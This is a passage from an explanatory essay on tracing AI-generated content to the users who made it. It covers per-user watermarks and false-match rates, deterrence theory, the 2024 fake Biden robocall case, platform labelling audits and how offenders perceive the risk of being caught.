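| European Union | Text, images, audio and video, with exceptions such as source code | A sign that AI was used; under the Code, usually signed metadata plus a watermark | Logging optional | Made by AI under the law itself; made by this service through the Code's detectors |
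| California | Images, audio and video from large services | Company, system and version, time, unique identifier | No list linking identifiers to accounts | Made by this service |
| China | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | Provider's name or code, and a number for each item | Verified identities and logs | Made by this person, if the logs link the item to an account |
| India | Realistic images, audio and video | A unique identifier or information about the tool | Warnings that the service may disclose a user's identity | Made by this service; a person only if the service knows who the user is |

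China comes closest to requiring everything needed to trace an AI output to a person. Elsewhere, legal requirements mostly let the public know that AI was used, and often whose AI it was. The user can be identified by name only if the provider has kept the right records and someone with the power to demand them makes the provider hand them over.

If someone repeated the fake Biden call with a voice service that followed the European Code, the watermark might survive the phone line, because signatories must make their marks withstand playback and re-recording where feasible. A journalist could then identify the service with a free detector instead of needing a specialist firm. The investigation would then continue much as it did in 2024, with the company searching for the account and relying on whatever payment details it had collected for its own purposes. Under California's rules, the identifier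 could speed up that search if the company had kept a list matching identifiers to accounts. In China, the service should already have verified the user's identity, but a phone call carries no file metadata, so investigators might struggle to work out which service to ask.

A made-up example shows how much the records matter. Suppose investigators can link 30 per cent of harmful fakes to a service, and providers can match 20 per cent of those to an account. Investigators would then reach an account in 0.30 × 0.20, or 6 per cent, of cases. If better marks let them link 90 per cent of fakes to a service and nothing else changed, they would reach an account in 18 per cent of cases. If providers also kept enough records to match 80 per cent of those fakes to an account, the share would rise to 72 per cent.

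## How a watermark can point to one user, and how it can point to the wrong one

A provider could tie outputs to accounts more directly by giving each customer a different watermark. The watermarks now common in Europe don't identify users, but the film industry has used customer-specific ones for years. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, notes that a watermark in a film shown at a cinema can help trace an illegal recording to the theatre, and even to the seat and time. An AI service would have to tell millions of customers apart, and the more customers it has, the more people it could wrongly blame.

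### A string for every account

*Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a system works. When someone opens an account, the provider assigns it a string of bits (ones and zeros) and stores the string in a database. A program called an encoder hides the string in everything the account generates. If a suspicious picture turns up, a second program, the decoder, reads a string from it. The provider compares that string with every string in the database and names the account with the closest match, if it is close enough.

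The match does not have to be perfect, because compressing or editing a picture can flip some of the bits. Suppose Ana's string is 10110010, Ben's is 01101100, and the decoder reads 10110110. Seven of the eight bits agree with Ana's string and three with Ben's. If the provider requires at least seven matches, it names Ana. Jiang and colleagues used 64 bits and required 90 per cent agreement, or at least 58 matching bits.

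Two users with similar strings are easy to confuse, so the provider picks each new string to be as different as possible from the existing ones. When Jiang and colleagues drew 100,000 strings at random, the most similar pair agreed in 56 of 64 places. Their selection method reduced that maximum to 47. At least 11 bits would then have to be misread for a marked picture to pass the 58-bit test for the wrong user.

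The tests used 100,000 simulated users and pictures from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2. When the pictures were unaltered, the system named the right user at least 98 per cent of the time for more than 99.9 per cent of users, and more than 94 per cent of the time for the user with the worst results. With a million users, average accuracy was close to 100 per cent. The watermark also survived ordinary JPEG compression, an easier test than deliberate removal, until the quality setting fell below 40, where the pictures had visibly deteriorated.

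A provider can also give each customer a separate secret key instead of a separate string. *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (Aremu, Zhang and Lukas, 2026) tested this with nine text methods and three image methods, all designed only to show that AI made an item. With 16 customers, every method traced at least 96 per cent of outputs to the right customer. A provider could therefore use an existing watermark to identify users by giving each one a different key, although 16 customers is a very small test.

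Text is harder to mark than pictures because it has fewer places to hide a string. When Jiang and colleagues marked passages of about 250 words, automatic paraphrasing cut correct attribution to nearly zero until they retrained the decoder on paraphrased text. Newer marks aim to carry more information. *PURA* (2026) describes one that could record the user, the time and the model version without changing how often the model chooses each word. But according to *Look It Up* (2026), researchers test most such methods on texts of about 200 tokens, which is longer than most product reviews and social media posts.

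Even a correct match may be weak evidence of who wrote a text. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) considers documents that mix human and AI writing, and suggests one key for text a model wrote from scratch and another for human drafts it only polished. Without separate keys, someone who used AI to correct the grammar of a letter would look the same as someone who had AI write it.

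### Matches by chance

A decoder reads a string from any picture, including a photograph that no AI made. In the simplest model, each bit of that string agrees with a given user's bit half the time, like a coin toss. The chance that at least 58 of 64 bits agree is:

(1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 + 635,376 + 7,624,512 + 74,974,368) ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 4.5 in a trillion

The numbers in brackets are how many strings differ from the user's string in zero places, one place, and so on up to six. They add up to about 83 million of the 18 quintillion possible strings.

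For one user this risk is negligible, but the provider compares the photograph with every user's string. If q is the chance of matching one user and N is the number of users, Jiang and colleagues show that the chance of matching anybody is at most:

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

For 100 million users, this is about 4.5 in 10,000. A provider that checked a million unmarked items could expect to wrongly match up to 450 of them to real customers.

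The result depends heavily on the length of the string and the number of matches required:

| String length | Matches required | Chance of matching one given user | Wrong matches per million unmarked items, with 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 29 | 1.3 in a million | Practically all items |
| 48 bits | 44 | 7.6 in 10 billion | 73,000 |
| 64 bits | 55 | 1.8 in a billion | 162,000 |
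| 64 bits | 58 | 4.5 in a trillion | 450 |
| 64 bits | 60 | 3.7 in 100 trillion | 4 |
| 128 bits | 116 | Less than 1 in a sextillion | Practically none |

The row with 55 matches uses the looser 85 per cent threshold that Jiang and colleagues chose for text. That threshold would be reasonable for a service with a few thousand users, but with 100 million, about one in six unmarked passages would match a user.

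These figures treat each bit as a fair coin toss. Jiang and colleagues found that some bits came out as 1 more often than 0, or the reverse. When they allowed each bit to agree with a user's string 55 per cent of the time instead of 50, their upper limit on the rate of wrong matches, for 100 million users and 58 matching bits, rose to 6 per cent, or 60,000 per million. The true rate is probably well below that, because in their smaller tests the limit was much higher than the rate they measured. But those tests used only 1,000 unmarked pictures, too few to reveal a rate of 450 in a million.

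A stricter threshold avoids most chance matches but misses more of the real ones. If editing has damaged a marked picture so that the decoder reads each bit correctly only 90 per cent of the time, the picture has a 54 per cent chance of reaching 58 matches but only a 22 per cent chance of reaching 60. Longer strings would help more, but they are harder to hide and read. Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy for the 1 per cent of users whose strings were read least accurately. With one of the methods they tested, the decoder read 97 per cent of these users' bits correctly when strings had 48 bits, 90 per cent with 64 bits and 84 per cent with 80.

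Investigators can also trust a match much more when they are testing a suspicion than when they are searching for suspects. Suppose a provider uses the 58-bit threshold to scan a million items from the internet, of which 1,000 carry its mark. It finds about 1,000 real matches and 450 false ones, so 31 per cent of its matches point to an innocent customer. If it checks only items that other evidence already connects to its service, and half of them carry its mark, fewer than one match in 2,000 is wrong. Checking against 100 suspects instead of 100 million customers also reduces the chance of a coincidental match to less than one in a billion.

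In *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, Fu and Russell (2025) found the same difficulty in text. If a detector labels a passage as AI-written whenever it matches at least one user, adding users makes it more likely to mislabel human writing. To fix this, they divide the words of a passage between two marks. Some words carry a general mark that is the same for everyone, and the rest identify the user. The detector checks for the general mark first, so its error rate on human writing no longer grows with the number of users. Dividing the words leaves fewer for each mark, which matters most in short texts.

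### Forged marks

A watermark can point to the wrong person by chance, but someone could also forge it deliberately, much as Steve Kramer made his robocalls display another person's phone number. According to Jiang and colleagues, forgery is easy for anyone with full access to the watermarking system and hard for outsiders, who don't know which string belongs to which user. One known forgery technique works against several older image watermarks, but when Jiang and colleagues tried it against three newer ones, it failed on all 1,000 pictures. *SAEMark* (2025), which proposes user-specific marks for text, does not claim that they resist forgery by someone who knows the keys.

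A provider that keeps a log of everything its model generates can partly check whether a watermark points to the right user. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) defines sound attribution by comparison with such a log, so that only text in the log can count as the provider's. If a mark points to Ana but her log contains nothing like the item, the provider has good reason to suspect a coincidence or a forgery. The log would not clear Ana if someone had stolen her password, because the item would have come from her account.

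RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) describes a watermark as a "flag of suspicion" more than a definitive sign that AI made something. Even more caution is needed when a watermark points to a particular user. A match is evidence against that user, but how strong it is depends on the detection threshold, the number of users, the security of the keys and whatever else investigators know.

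### What wrongful punishment does to deterrence

Errors can weaken deterrence in two ways. If guilty people escape, crime becomes more attractive, and if innocent people suffer punishment, honesty becomes less attractive. Png added both errors to Becker's model in 1986, and Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, set out the resulting rule. A risk-neutral person, meaning one who cares only about average gains and losses, obeys the law if:

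gain < (chance of punishment if guilty − chance of punishment if innocent) × cost of punishment

In the earlier example, a 10 per cent chance of losing $10,000 was enough to deter a fraudster with $800 to gain. If innocent people run a 3 per cent risk of the same punishment, the expected loss that committing fraud adds falls from $1,000 to 0.07 × $10,000, or $700. The fraud now pays, although the risk to guilty people has not changed.

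Rizzolli and Stanca tested the idea with students in Milan. Each student started with €10 and could take another €10 from a stranger, at the risk of a €10 fine. When the experimenters fined every thief and nobody else, 29 per cent stole. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81 per cent stole. When the experimenters fined every thief and also half of the honest students, 87 per cent stole. In a second study, in which each student made only one choice, 75 per cent stole when half of the thieves escaped and 92 per cent stole when half of the honest students were fined along with every thief.

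*In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) argues that several psychological factors make wrongful convictions more harmful to deterrence than wrongful acquittals. The experiment gives this view only limited support. Rizzolli and Stanca repeated it with different starting sums, so that the money at stake mattered equally to students facing either kind of error, and the difference between the two errors' effects on deterrence disappeared. Punishing innocent people had seemed to harm deterrence more because a €10 fine hurts more when it takes a person's last €10.

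The error rates in this experiment were also very high. Suppose a service with 100 million users checks 10 million unmarked items a year at the 58-bit threshold, and every wrong match leads to punishment. About 4,500 people would be wrongly punished each year. But each user's risk would be only 4.5 in 100,000, which, multiplied by $10,000, would reduce the expected cost of fraud by just 45 cents. Random matches at this rate would harm the people wrongly accused much more than they would weaken deterrence.

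Even that small effect may be an overestimate. Henrik Lando argued in 2006 that punishing the wrong person for a real crime need not weaken deterrence. Someone with a 3 per cent risk of being blamed for a stranger's fraud faces that risk whether or not they commit fraud themselves. If their own fraud carries a separate 10 per cent risk, committing it raises their total risk from 3 to 12.7 per cent, an increase of 9.7 points. That adds $970 to their expected penalty, almost as much as before and still more than the $800 they would gain from the fraud.

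Lando's point applies to most errors in tracing users, where somebody did make the harmful item but the trace identifies the wrong person. It doesn't apply to a student whose own essay a detector wrongly flags as AI-written. She runs that risk only if she writes the essay herself, so the more often detectors make this mistake, the less she gains by doing the work. The Milan experiment resembles her case because the honest students paid fines for thefts that had not happened.

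### When better detection backfires

False matches can also make investigators doubt the true ones. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model this problem for cyberattacks between states in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. Several potential attackers face one defender, who sees an uncertain signal of whether an attack took place and who was behind it. The defender gains from retaliating against the guilty party and loses from retaliating against an innocent one, so she retaliates only when she is confident enough. Attackers know this and strike when the gain exceeds the added risk of retaliation.

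In such a world, each attacker's behaviour affects the others. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and everyone else less, so the others can attack more safely. This makes the effects of better information hard to see by looking at one attacker at a time. Baliga and colleagues prove that fewer false alarms always improve deterrence. Detecting more attacks also improves it, as long as the defender can identify the newly detected attackers or her ability to identify attackers stays the same. But when a signal is too weak to justify retaliation against the real attacker and makes the defender suspect others, she would be better off not detecting the attack.

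Detecting more attacks can backfire if the new ones are hard to attribute. In one of their examples, the defender is Iran, which retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and recognises the rest as probably Israeli. It also misses a third of Saudi attacks, mistakes another third for Israeli ones and identifies the rest with certainty. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran is 76 per cent sure that it is, so it retaliates. Israel then attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent.

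Now suppose Iran starts to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi might now be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. Some of these Saudi attacks look Israeli, so when an attack looks Israeli, Iran can be only 67 per cent sure that it is. Iran then stops retaliating against Israel too, and both countries attack whenever they can, even though Iran detects more attacks than before.

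An AI provider could make a similar mistake by lowering its threshold to catch more damaged marks. Suppose it closes an account only when it is at least 75 per cent sure, and scans a million items of which 1,000 carry its mark. If it accepts 55 matching bits, it finds nearly every marked item but also gets about 162,000 wrong matches, so fewer than 1 per cent of its matches are right. If it requires 60 bits, it gets about 4 wrong matches. Even if damage left only 220 of the marked items above that threshold, 98 per cent of its matches would be right, and it could close accounts based on them. The stricter detector therefore deters more misuse, although it finds fewer marked items. A provider could also keep the lower threshold but close accounts only after strong matches, and look for other evidence when fewer bits agree.

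Stronger evidence can also cause problems. In another example from Baliga and colleagues, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses. When an attack seems to come from North Korea but the code is missing, American officials become less willing to blame North Korea. In the example, this raises the probability of an attack from a quarter to a third. Similarly, once investigators expect every fake from a service to carry a clear mark, they may wrongly rule out that service when the mark is missing or damaged. ElevenLabs' own checker failed to recognise the Biden recording until Pindrop cleaned up the audio.

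The model suits a few rival states better than millions of customers, since one more fraudster among millions barely reduces suspicion of the others. Its central point, that detection deters only if it leaves someone confident enough to act, still applies to providers. Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender does better by committing to a response in advance, but that the best policy may be to respond more mildly when attribution is especially unclear.

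### Attribution as monitoring

A mark that lets a provider trace one fraudulent picture also lets it trace everything else the same customer publishes. Aremu and colleagues give the example of an authority that obtains a provider's detector and list of users for one investigation. If the authority keeps both, it can continue linking anonymous posts to the same accounts until the keys change. Fu and Russell warn that a user-specific watermark could also identify people who use AI to rephrase a text to hide their identity.

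Outsiders may also be able to tell the marks apart. Aremu and colleagues gave 16 simulated customers different keys and trained a program to identify each customer from up to 4,000 of their outputs. Without the keys or the detector, the program correctly identified the source of 73 per cent of new texts for one text method and 91 per cent of new pictures for one image method, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing. When all the customers shared one key, accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing, so the program had been relying on differences between the marks.

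This shows that the risk is real, but not that strangers can already unmask ordinary users. Few people publish 4,000 items under a known name, and real services have far more than 16 customers. In a test aimed at one customer, the classifier found all 100 of that customer's texts but also attributed 48 of 1,500 texts by others to that customer. At that error rate, if one anonymous text in 1,000 came from the target, the classifier would wrongly flag about 32 texts for each one it correctly identified.

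One reply to the privacy objection is that watermarks add no new risk, because providers can already log every request. Aremu and colleagues answer that a log stays with the provider, while a watermark travels with the content and can be read by anyone who has the detector. Another reply is that tracing is the purpose of the system. Aremu and colleagues accept this for an authorised investigation but object to repeated, open-ended use. Fu and Russell point out that user-specific marks could protect privacy if they let a provider find spammers without monitoring every customer. That benefit depends on the provider giving up the monitoring, which the technology does not require.

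Some safeguards would weaken deterrence only slightly. A provider could regularly change each customer's key and keep the old keys private. Outsiders would then find it harder to learn a mark, but the provider could still trace it. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that only the provider or another trusted body should be able to check whose mark an item carries. Other safeguards conflict directly with deterrence. If 1,000 customers share a key, a match leaves investigators with 1,000 suspects. If the provider deletes its list of keys after six months, nobody can use it to trace a journalist's anonymous writing or a fraudulent recording from last year.

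## From a traced output to a consequence

Even a provider that keeps its keys and logs for years can trace only the items that somebody brings to it. When a harmful fake leaves an AI service with its mark intact, its maker faces consequences only if someone checks the mark, the provider matches the item to an account, the account leads to a person, and a court, platform, school or employer then acts. In tests, the first step often fails. The fake Biden call of January 2024 is an example of how the later steps can go, and regulators and courts documented it from the script to the last judgment. Investigators identified the man behind the calls within weeks, but a jury acquitted him, and he told the Associated Press that he would not pay his $6 million fine.

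### Who checks the mark

Someone who suspects a fake can check it by hand if the provider offers a detector. In August 2026, when European and Californian rules on detection began to apply, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 large providers, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and ElevenLabs. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image made with the company's own tool. Some of the seven may have been waiting for Europe's later deadline in December, but California's law allowed no such delay.

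The available detectors also can't check everything. EBU Spotlight (2026) noted that OpenAI's public tool could check still images and audio but not video, so journalists tried uploading screenshots from suspicious clips. Detectors can work well on material that suits them. In five tests by NewsGuard, Google's Gemini recognised every image from Google's own generator, although five images are too few to establish a detection rate.

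Most people who see a fake will never use a detector. Social media platforms can more easily check files for marks, because every file passes through their computers before anyone sees it. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55 per cent. The only videos TikTok labelled were made with its own AI tool.

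A smaller test that month had a worse result. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made one video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried content credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to read. All eight platforms removed the credentials, so an investigator trying to trace a downloaded copy would have needed the original file, or a watermark and a detector that could read it.

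By March 2026, when Indicator repeated its audit, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 items, or 14 per cent.

Much of the remaining failure came from incompatible formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Google put the AI notice inside a C2PA credential, while Meta put it in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn read the credentials but missed Meta's notices, and Instagram seemed to do the opposite. Pinterest looked for both, but could not read Google's more complex version of the credential. If the reporter posted similar numbers of items from each of the three companies, missing one company's notices would by itself explain why LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67 per cent. Where the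 formats matched, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Platforms can therefore read intact marks reliably when their software supports them, so the low rates elsewhere need not be permanent.

These audits count visible labels, which are an imperfect measure of whether a platform read the mark. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data and sometimes use it only internally. A platform could limit the spread of a marked video without telling viewers why. It can also label a video without searching for the account that made it.

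### Tracing the Biden call

The morning after the New Hampshire calls, the former party chair whose number Steve Kramer had displayed on caller ID reported them to the state's attorney general. Two investigations then ran in parallel, one starting from the voice and the other from the phone network. The dates below come mainly from FCC and state records.

| Date in 2024 | What people learned | How they learned it |
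|---|---|---|
| 25 January | ElevenLabs' software had probably made the voice | Pindrop's analysis of the sound |
| By 27 January | Which ElevenLabs account had made it | The company's own search |
| 31 January | Lingo Telecom had carried many of the calls for Life Corporation | A traceback through phone companies' records |
| 7 February | Kramer had ordered the calls | Life Corporation's reply to a subpoena |
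| 23 February | A New Orleans magician had made the recording | The magician told NBC News |
| 26 February | Kramer accepted responsibility | His own public statement |

To identify the tool, Pindrop looked for faint statistical traces that speech generators leave in sound, such as irregularities in the "f" and "s" sounds of words like "preference". Watermarks and metadata played no evident part. Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*, estimated a 99 per cent likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs or a system with similar components. Balasubramaniyan runs Pindrop, which sells this kind of analysis, so there is reason for some caution about the figure. The magician later confirmed that he had used ElevenLabs.

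Tracing the voice was faster at first. ElevenLabs had reportedly suspended the account within six days of the calls, before the phone investigators had publicly named a company. But investigators don't seem to have combined the two lines of evidence. Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether ElevenLabs gave the customer's card details to the authorities. Ten days after their report, the New Hampshire Department of Justice named Life Corporation as the source of the calls in its *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024), but said it could not yet confirm that ElevenLabs' software had made the recording. When the FCC later described how the magician made it, the commission relied on Pindrop's analysis and the NBC interview, and cited no records from ElevenLabs.

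Tracing the calls through phone companies worked because investigators already had a procedure for it. An industry group that the FCC approved for this work asks a phone company which company sent it the call, then asks that company the same question. The state and the FCC could also subpoena everyone in the chain. Investigators learned Kramer's name 17 days after the calls, more than two weeks before the magician spoke in public.

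A watermark that survived the phone line might have spared Pindrop its four days of work. If ElevenLabs had also passed on the customer's details, and the magician had talked to investigators, they might have reached Kramer in late January instead of early February. A gain of a week or two is small in a case that took almost 17 months to reach a verdict. The gain would have been much larger if Kramer had spread the recording through anonymous social media accounts, with no phone companies to question.

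The provider's log could also have proved only part of the case, perhaps that the magician typed the script and downloaded the audio. Kramer himself said the magician did not know how Kramer would use it. The FCC had to prove that Kramer knowingly displayed a false number and intended to deceive voters. It did so with his emails to the calling firm, a payment from his father's account to the magician, and a recorded interview in which he explained his choices and called choosing the party chair's number "a deliberate move by me".

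Kramer seems to have misjudged how easily investigators could trace the calls. The magician later declared that Kramer had told him by phone that nobody could trace a call with a false number. He also said that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. Kramer told the jury that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI, yet he kept silent for five weeks, until the magician named him. He may have wanted the calls to get attention without being connected to them. Whatever his motive, the risk of identification was high, and his statement to the magician suggests that he thought it was close to zero.

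### What the penalties came to

Four months after the calls, New Hampshire charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 counts of impersonating a candidate. In the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024), Attorney General John Formella said he hoped the state and federal cases would "send a strong deterrent signal" to anyone thinking of interfering with elections. Prosecutors had brought the state charges in four counties. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports that the courts combined them into one trial on 22 counts.

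Nobody at the trial disputed who had organised the calls. Kramer's defence was that the law didn't cover them. Ramer reported that Kramer argued the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national Democratic Party had not approved. His lawyers added that the message never named Biden, who was not a declared candidate in the primary. The jury acquitted Kramer on every count. Better attribution could not have changed that verdict, since the prosecution already had a confession.

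The FCC's $6 million fine was easier to impose than to collect. The commission verified 3,000 of the 9,581 calls, set a penalty of $1,000 for each verified call, and doubled the total because it considered the conduct especially serious. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), a case about fines on two phone companies, the U.S. Supreme Court made clear that such an order does not by itself oblige anyone to pay. If the recipient refuses, the Justice Department can sue within five years, but it must prove the whole case to a jury that is not bound by the FCC's findings. The deadline to sue over Kramer's fine is September 2029.

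TechYes (2019) cites a Wall Street Journal count that the FCC had imposed more than $208 million in fines for illegal robocalls since 2015 and collected $6,790. At that rate, about 3 cents for every $1,000, a $6 million fine would cost its target $196 on average, slightly more than the $150 that Kramer paid for the recording. The count is old, and some of those cases may have been unfinished, but it shows why the size of a fine is a poor guide to the expected penalty.

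The voters' lawsuit had more success, partly because Kramer ignored it. When a defendant never responds, an American court treats the factual claims against him as admitted. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) lists what each of the three voters could claim: $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under two state election laws. The magistrate judge recommended tripling the $2,500 to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. Kramer's acquittal did not prevent the awards, since the civil claims rested on different laws and needed only to be more likely true than not. The district judge accepted the awards, The Laconia Daily Sun reported. He also permanently barred Kramer from organising similar calls in any US election, according to the League of Women Voters, a plaintiff in the case. The ban may matter more than the money, because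 a court can punish someone who defies its order.

The companies that carried the calls faced consequences sooner. Lingo cut off Life Corporation once it learned of the investigation. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the FCC warned Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls and told other phone companies that they could refuse all its traffic if it did not act within 48 hours. That August, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully. A phone company that depends on a regulator and on other carriers has more to lose than a consultant who ignores official letters. Rules that hold AI services responsible for what their customers do could use the same pressure, although they would make services more careful rather than directly raise the risk to users.

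Different penalties also require different strengths of evidence. A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. In the earlier example of a provider that scanned a million items for watermarks, only 31 per cent of matches pointed to the right customer, so a match without other evidence would fail even the civil test. A platform, school or employer can apply its own rules without waiting for a court, so it can respond faster, but this also makes a mistaken match more dangerous. ElevenLabs closed the magician's account in under a week, which was the fastest penalty anyone in the case received. He had earned $150 and may not have known what the recording was for.

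### Losing the audience

A fake can also fail because people stop believing or sharing it. A mark showing that AI was used is enough for this if a platform turns the mark into a label and viewers respond to it.

Experiments suggest that people respond to AI labels and warnings in some ways more than others. *The Repost* (2026), a bulletin from Australia's RMIT University, cites studies in which AI labels made people more sceptical of articles and less willing to share them. Warnings on deepfake videos also made people less likely to believe the videos' claims. Other studies found that labels may do little to make an article less persuasive. In one recent experiment, people kept relying on what they had seen in a deepfake even after researchers told them it had been fabricated with AI.

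These findings are compatible, because people can know that a video is fake and still be influenced by it. Someone who watches a politician appear to take a bribe may accept that the scene never happened and still trust the politician less. A label is therefore more likely to reduce the spread of a fake than to undo its effect on the people who see it. An account that earns money from views would lose income if fewer people shared its videos. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake to humiliate a classmate may still succeed, because the picture can hurt her even if every viewer knows it is fake. A label does not affect a phone fraudster unless it reaches the victim during the call.

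In the most relevant European study, few harmful fakes carried a label. In October 2025, professional fact-checkers examined samples of posts from six large platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. They found AI-made images or video in 24 per cent of the misleading posts on TikTok and 19 per cent of those on YouTube. According to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, only 16.5 per cent of the AI-made misinformation across the platforms had a visible label, and the items in the sample had about 34 million views in total. This rate measures what audiences saw after all the earlier steps, so it is not directly comparable with Indicator's. Some of the fakes may have come from tools that add no mark, or may have lost their marks before posting.

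Unreliable accounts also did not appear to lose much money. Among YouTube channels large enough to earn advertising income, 81 per cent of those with low credibility seemed to be receiving it, compared with 90 per cent of those with high credibility. On Facebook the gap was wider, at 22 per cent against 51. These figures cover accounts that repeatedly spread misinformation of any kind, including many that don't use AI. They still suggest that platforms often don't stop payments, even though this penalty is easy to apply. A platform can stop paying an account it already controls without going to court or knowing the owner's legal name.

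Labels might also make unlabelled fakes more convincing, if viewers come to assume that anything without a label is real. The more fakes a platform labels, the more reasonable that assumption is. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 videos on a platform are made by AI. Before labelling begins, any given video has a 10 per cent chance of being synthetic. If the platform labels 67 of the 100, matching LinkedIn's and Pinterest's rates in the March audit, 33 synthetic videos remain among the 933 without labels, and the chance that an unlabelled video is synthetic falls to 3.5 per cent. If it labels 14, matching Instagram's rate, 86 remain among 986, and the chance is still 8.7 per cent.

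If a platform labels most AI-generated videos, a missing label is useful evidence that a video is real. A missing label means almost nothing on a platform that labels few of them, but viewers who don't know the platform's record may trust it just as much. As labelling improves, fewer fakes go unlabelled, but people have more reason to believe the ones that do. That extra trust would benefit anyone whose tool added no mark or who removed the mark before posting.

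## How offenders would judge the risk of being traced

Labels influence the people who see a fake, but tracing can deter the person who makes it only by changing what that person expects beforehand. Steve Kramer seems to have thought that nobody could trace his calls, and a better tracing system would not have changed his mind unless he had heard of it and believed that it worked.

### How closely beliefs follow the real risk

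Pickett and Roche (2016), in *Arrested Development*, point out that deterrence theory assumes that people weigh the risk of punishment before they offend, and that their beliefs about the risk rise and fall with the real risk. Researchers often take the second assumption for granted. Kleck (2016) reports in *Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks* that more than 80 per cent of the deterrence research in economics journals compares punishment and crime across whole populations, without asking anyone how risky they believe offending is.

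For *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (2005), Kleck, Sever and colleagues telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States and asked how certain, severe and swift punishment was in their county for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary. They then compared the answers with data on actual punishment. If people's beliefs follow actual punishment levels, residents of counties that punish more burglars should think that burglars there run a higher risk. Of 20 such comparisons, two showed the expected relationship, one showed the opposite and 17 showed no clear relationship. With 20 comparisons, about one would normally look significant by chance. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, criminals and non-criminals did not differ in how they perceived the risk.

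Pickett and Roche report that several other studies tested the same assumption and found no link. Robert Apel and Daniel Nagin have dismissed these results in a series of reviews, arguing that the methods were flawed. Pickett and Roche call the dismissal premature. They add that the theory of police as "sentinels" depends on the link these studies failed to find.

Other evidence is more favourable to deterrence. The review *Deterrence Perceptions* (2021) also finds that the average citizen estimates the chance of punishment badly. But young people and offenders give more accurate answers when researchers ask them about common offences such as drinking and cannabis use. A 2022 review in the *Annual Review of Criminology* concludes that people notice changes in enforcement, especially when the changes affect something they do themselves.

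These findings can all be true. A resident of one city has no reason to know how its burglary arrests compare with another city's, but a burglar may well notice when police start watching his street. People's first guess about a risk may also be almost arbitrary, even though they adjust it sensibly when something changes. *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research* uses this idea from behavioural economics to try to reconcile the two camps. If it applies to AI misuse, the real rate of tracing would matter less than whether users notice a change in it.

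### Hidden marks and public threats

A hidden watermark, unlike a police officer on a street corner, doesn't change people's beliefs about the risk of being caught just by being there. Users will see no difference between pictures they generate the day before a provenance mandate takes effect and the day after. Their beliefs will change only through announcements, news stories, or their own or other people's experiences.

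It is unclear how many users know that their outputs carry marks. To be deterred, they must also believe that someone could trace the mark to their account and would bother to do so. Someone who has seen "AI-generated" labels on Instagram may know that marks exist without having considered either point. *Deterrence Perceptions* describes a similar gap in criminal law, where the public knows fairly well which penalties the law allows but not how likely they are. Asking people only whether they had heard of watermarks would therefore overestimate how many the marks might deter.

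Ignorance can also strengthen deterrence. Tyler observes that legal systems rely heavily on ordinary people overestimating the risk of being caught. A user of Claude might wrongly assume that its watermark contains their name, but this would deter only people who had not checked.

Publicity can raise the perceived risk, but the effect may not last. Tyler describes research by H. Laurence Ross on a publicised crackdown on drunk driving. Offences fell at first, then returned to their previous level as the public gradually realised that the chance of being caught was low even during a crackdown. If an AI company announced a tracing system and then closed few accounts, misuse would probably fall and recover in much the same way.

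News about other people's punishment is an unreliable substitute. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, studied "booters", illegal services that knock a website or a person offline by flooding the connection with traffic. It found that highly publicised court cases against people involved in these attacks had no consistent effect on the number of attacks. A publicised prosecution can also end in acquittal, as Kramer's did.

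### Learning from ten unpunished uses

People also learn from their own offences. In a simple model, a person's new estimate of the risk is a weighted average of the old estimate and recent experience:

new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × (times caught ÷ offences)

The weight, w, lies between 0 and 1. It is larger when the person has a lot of recent experience compared with what they knew before.

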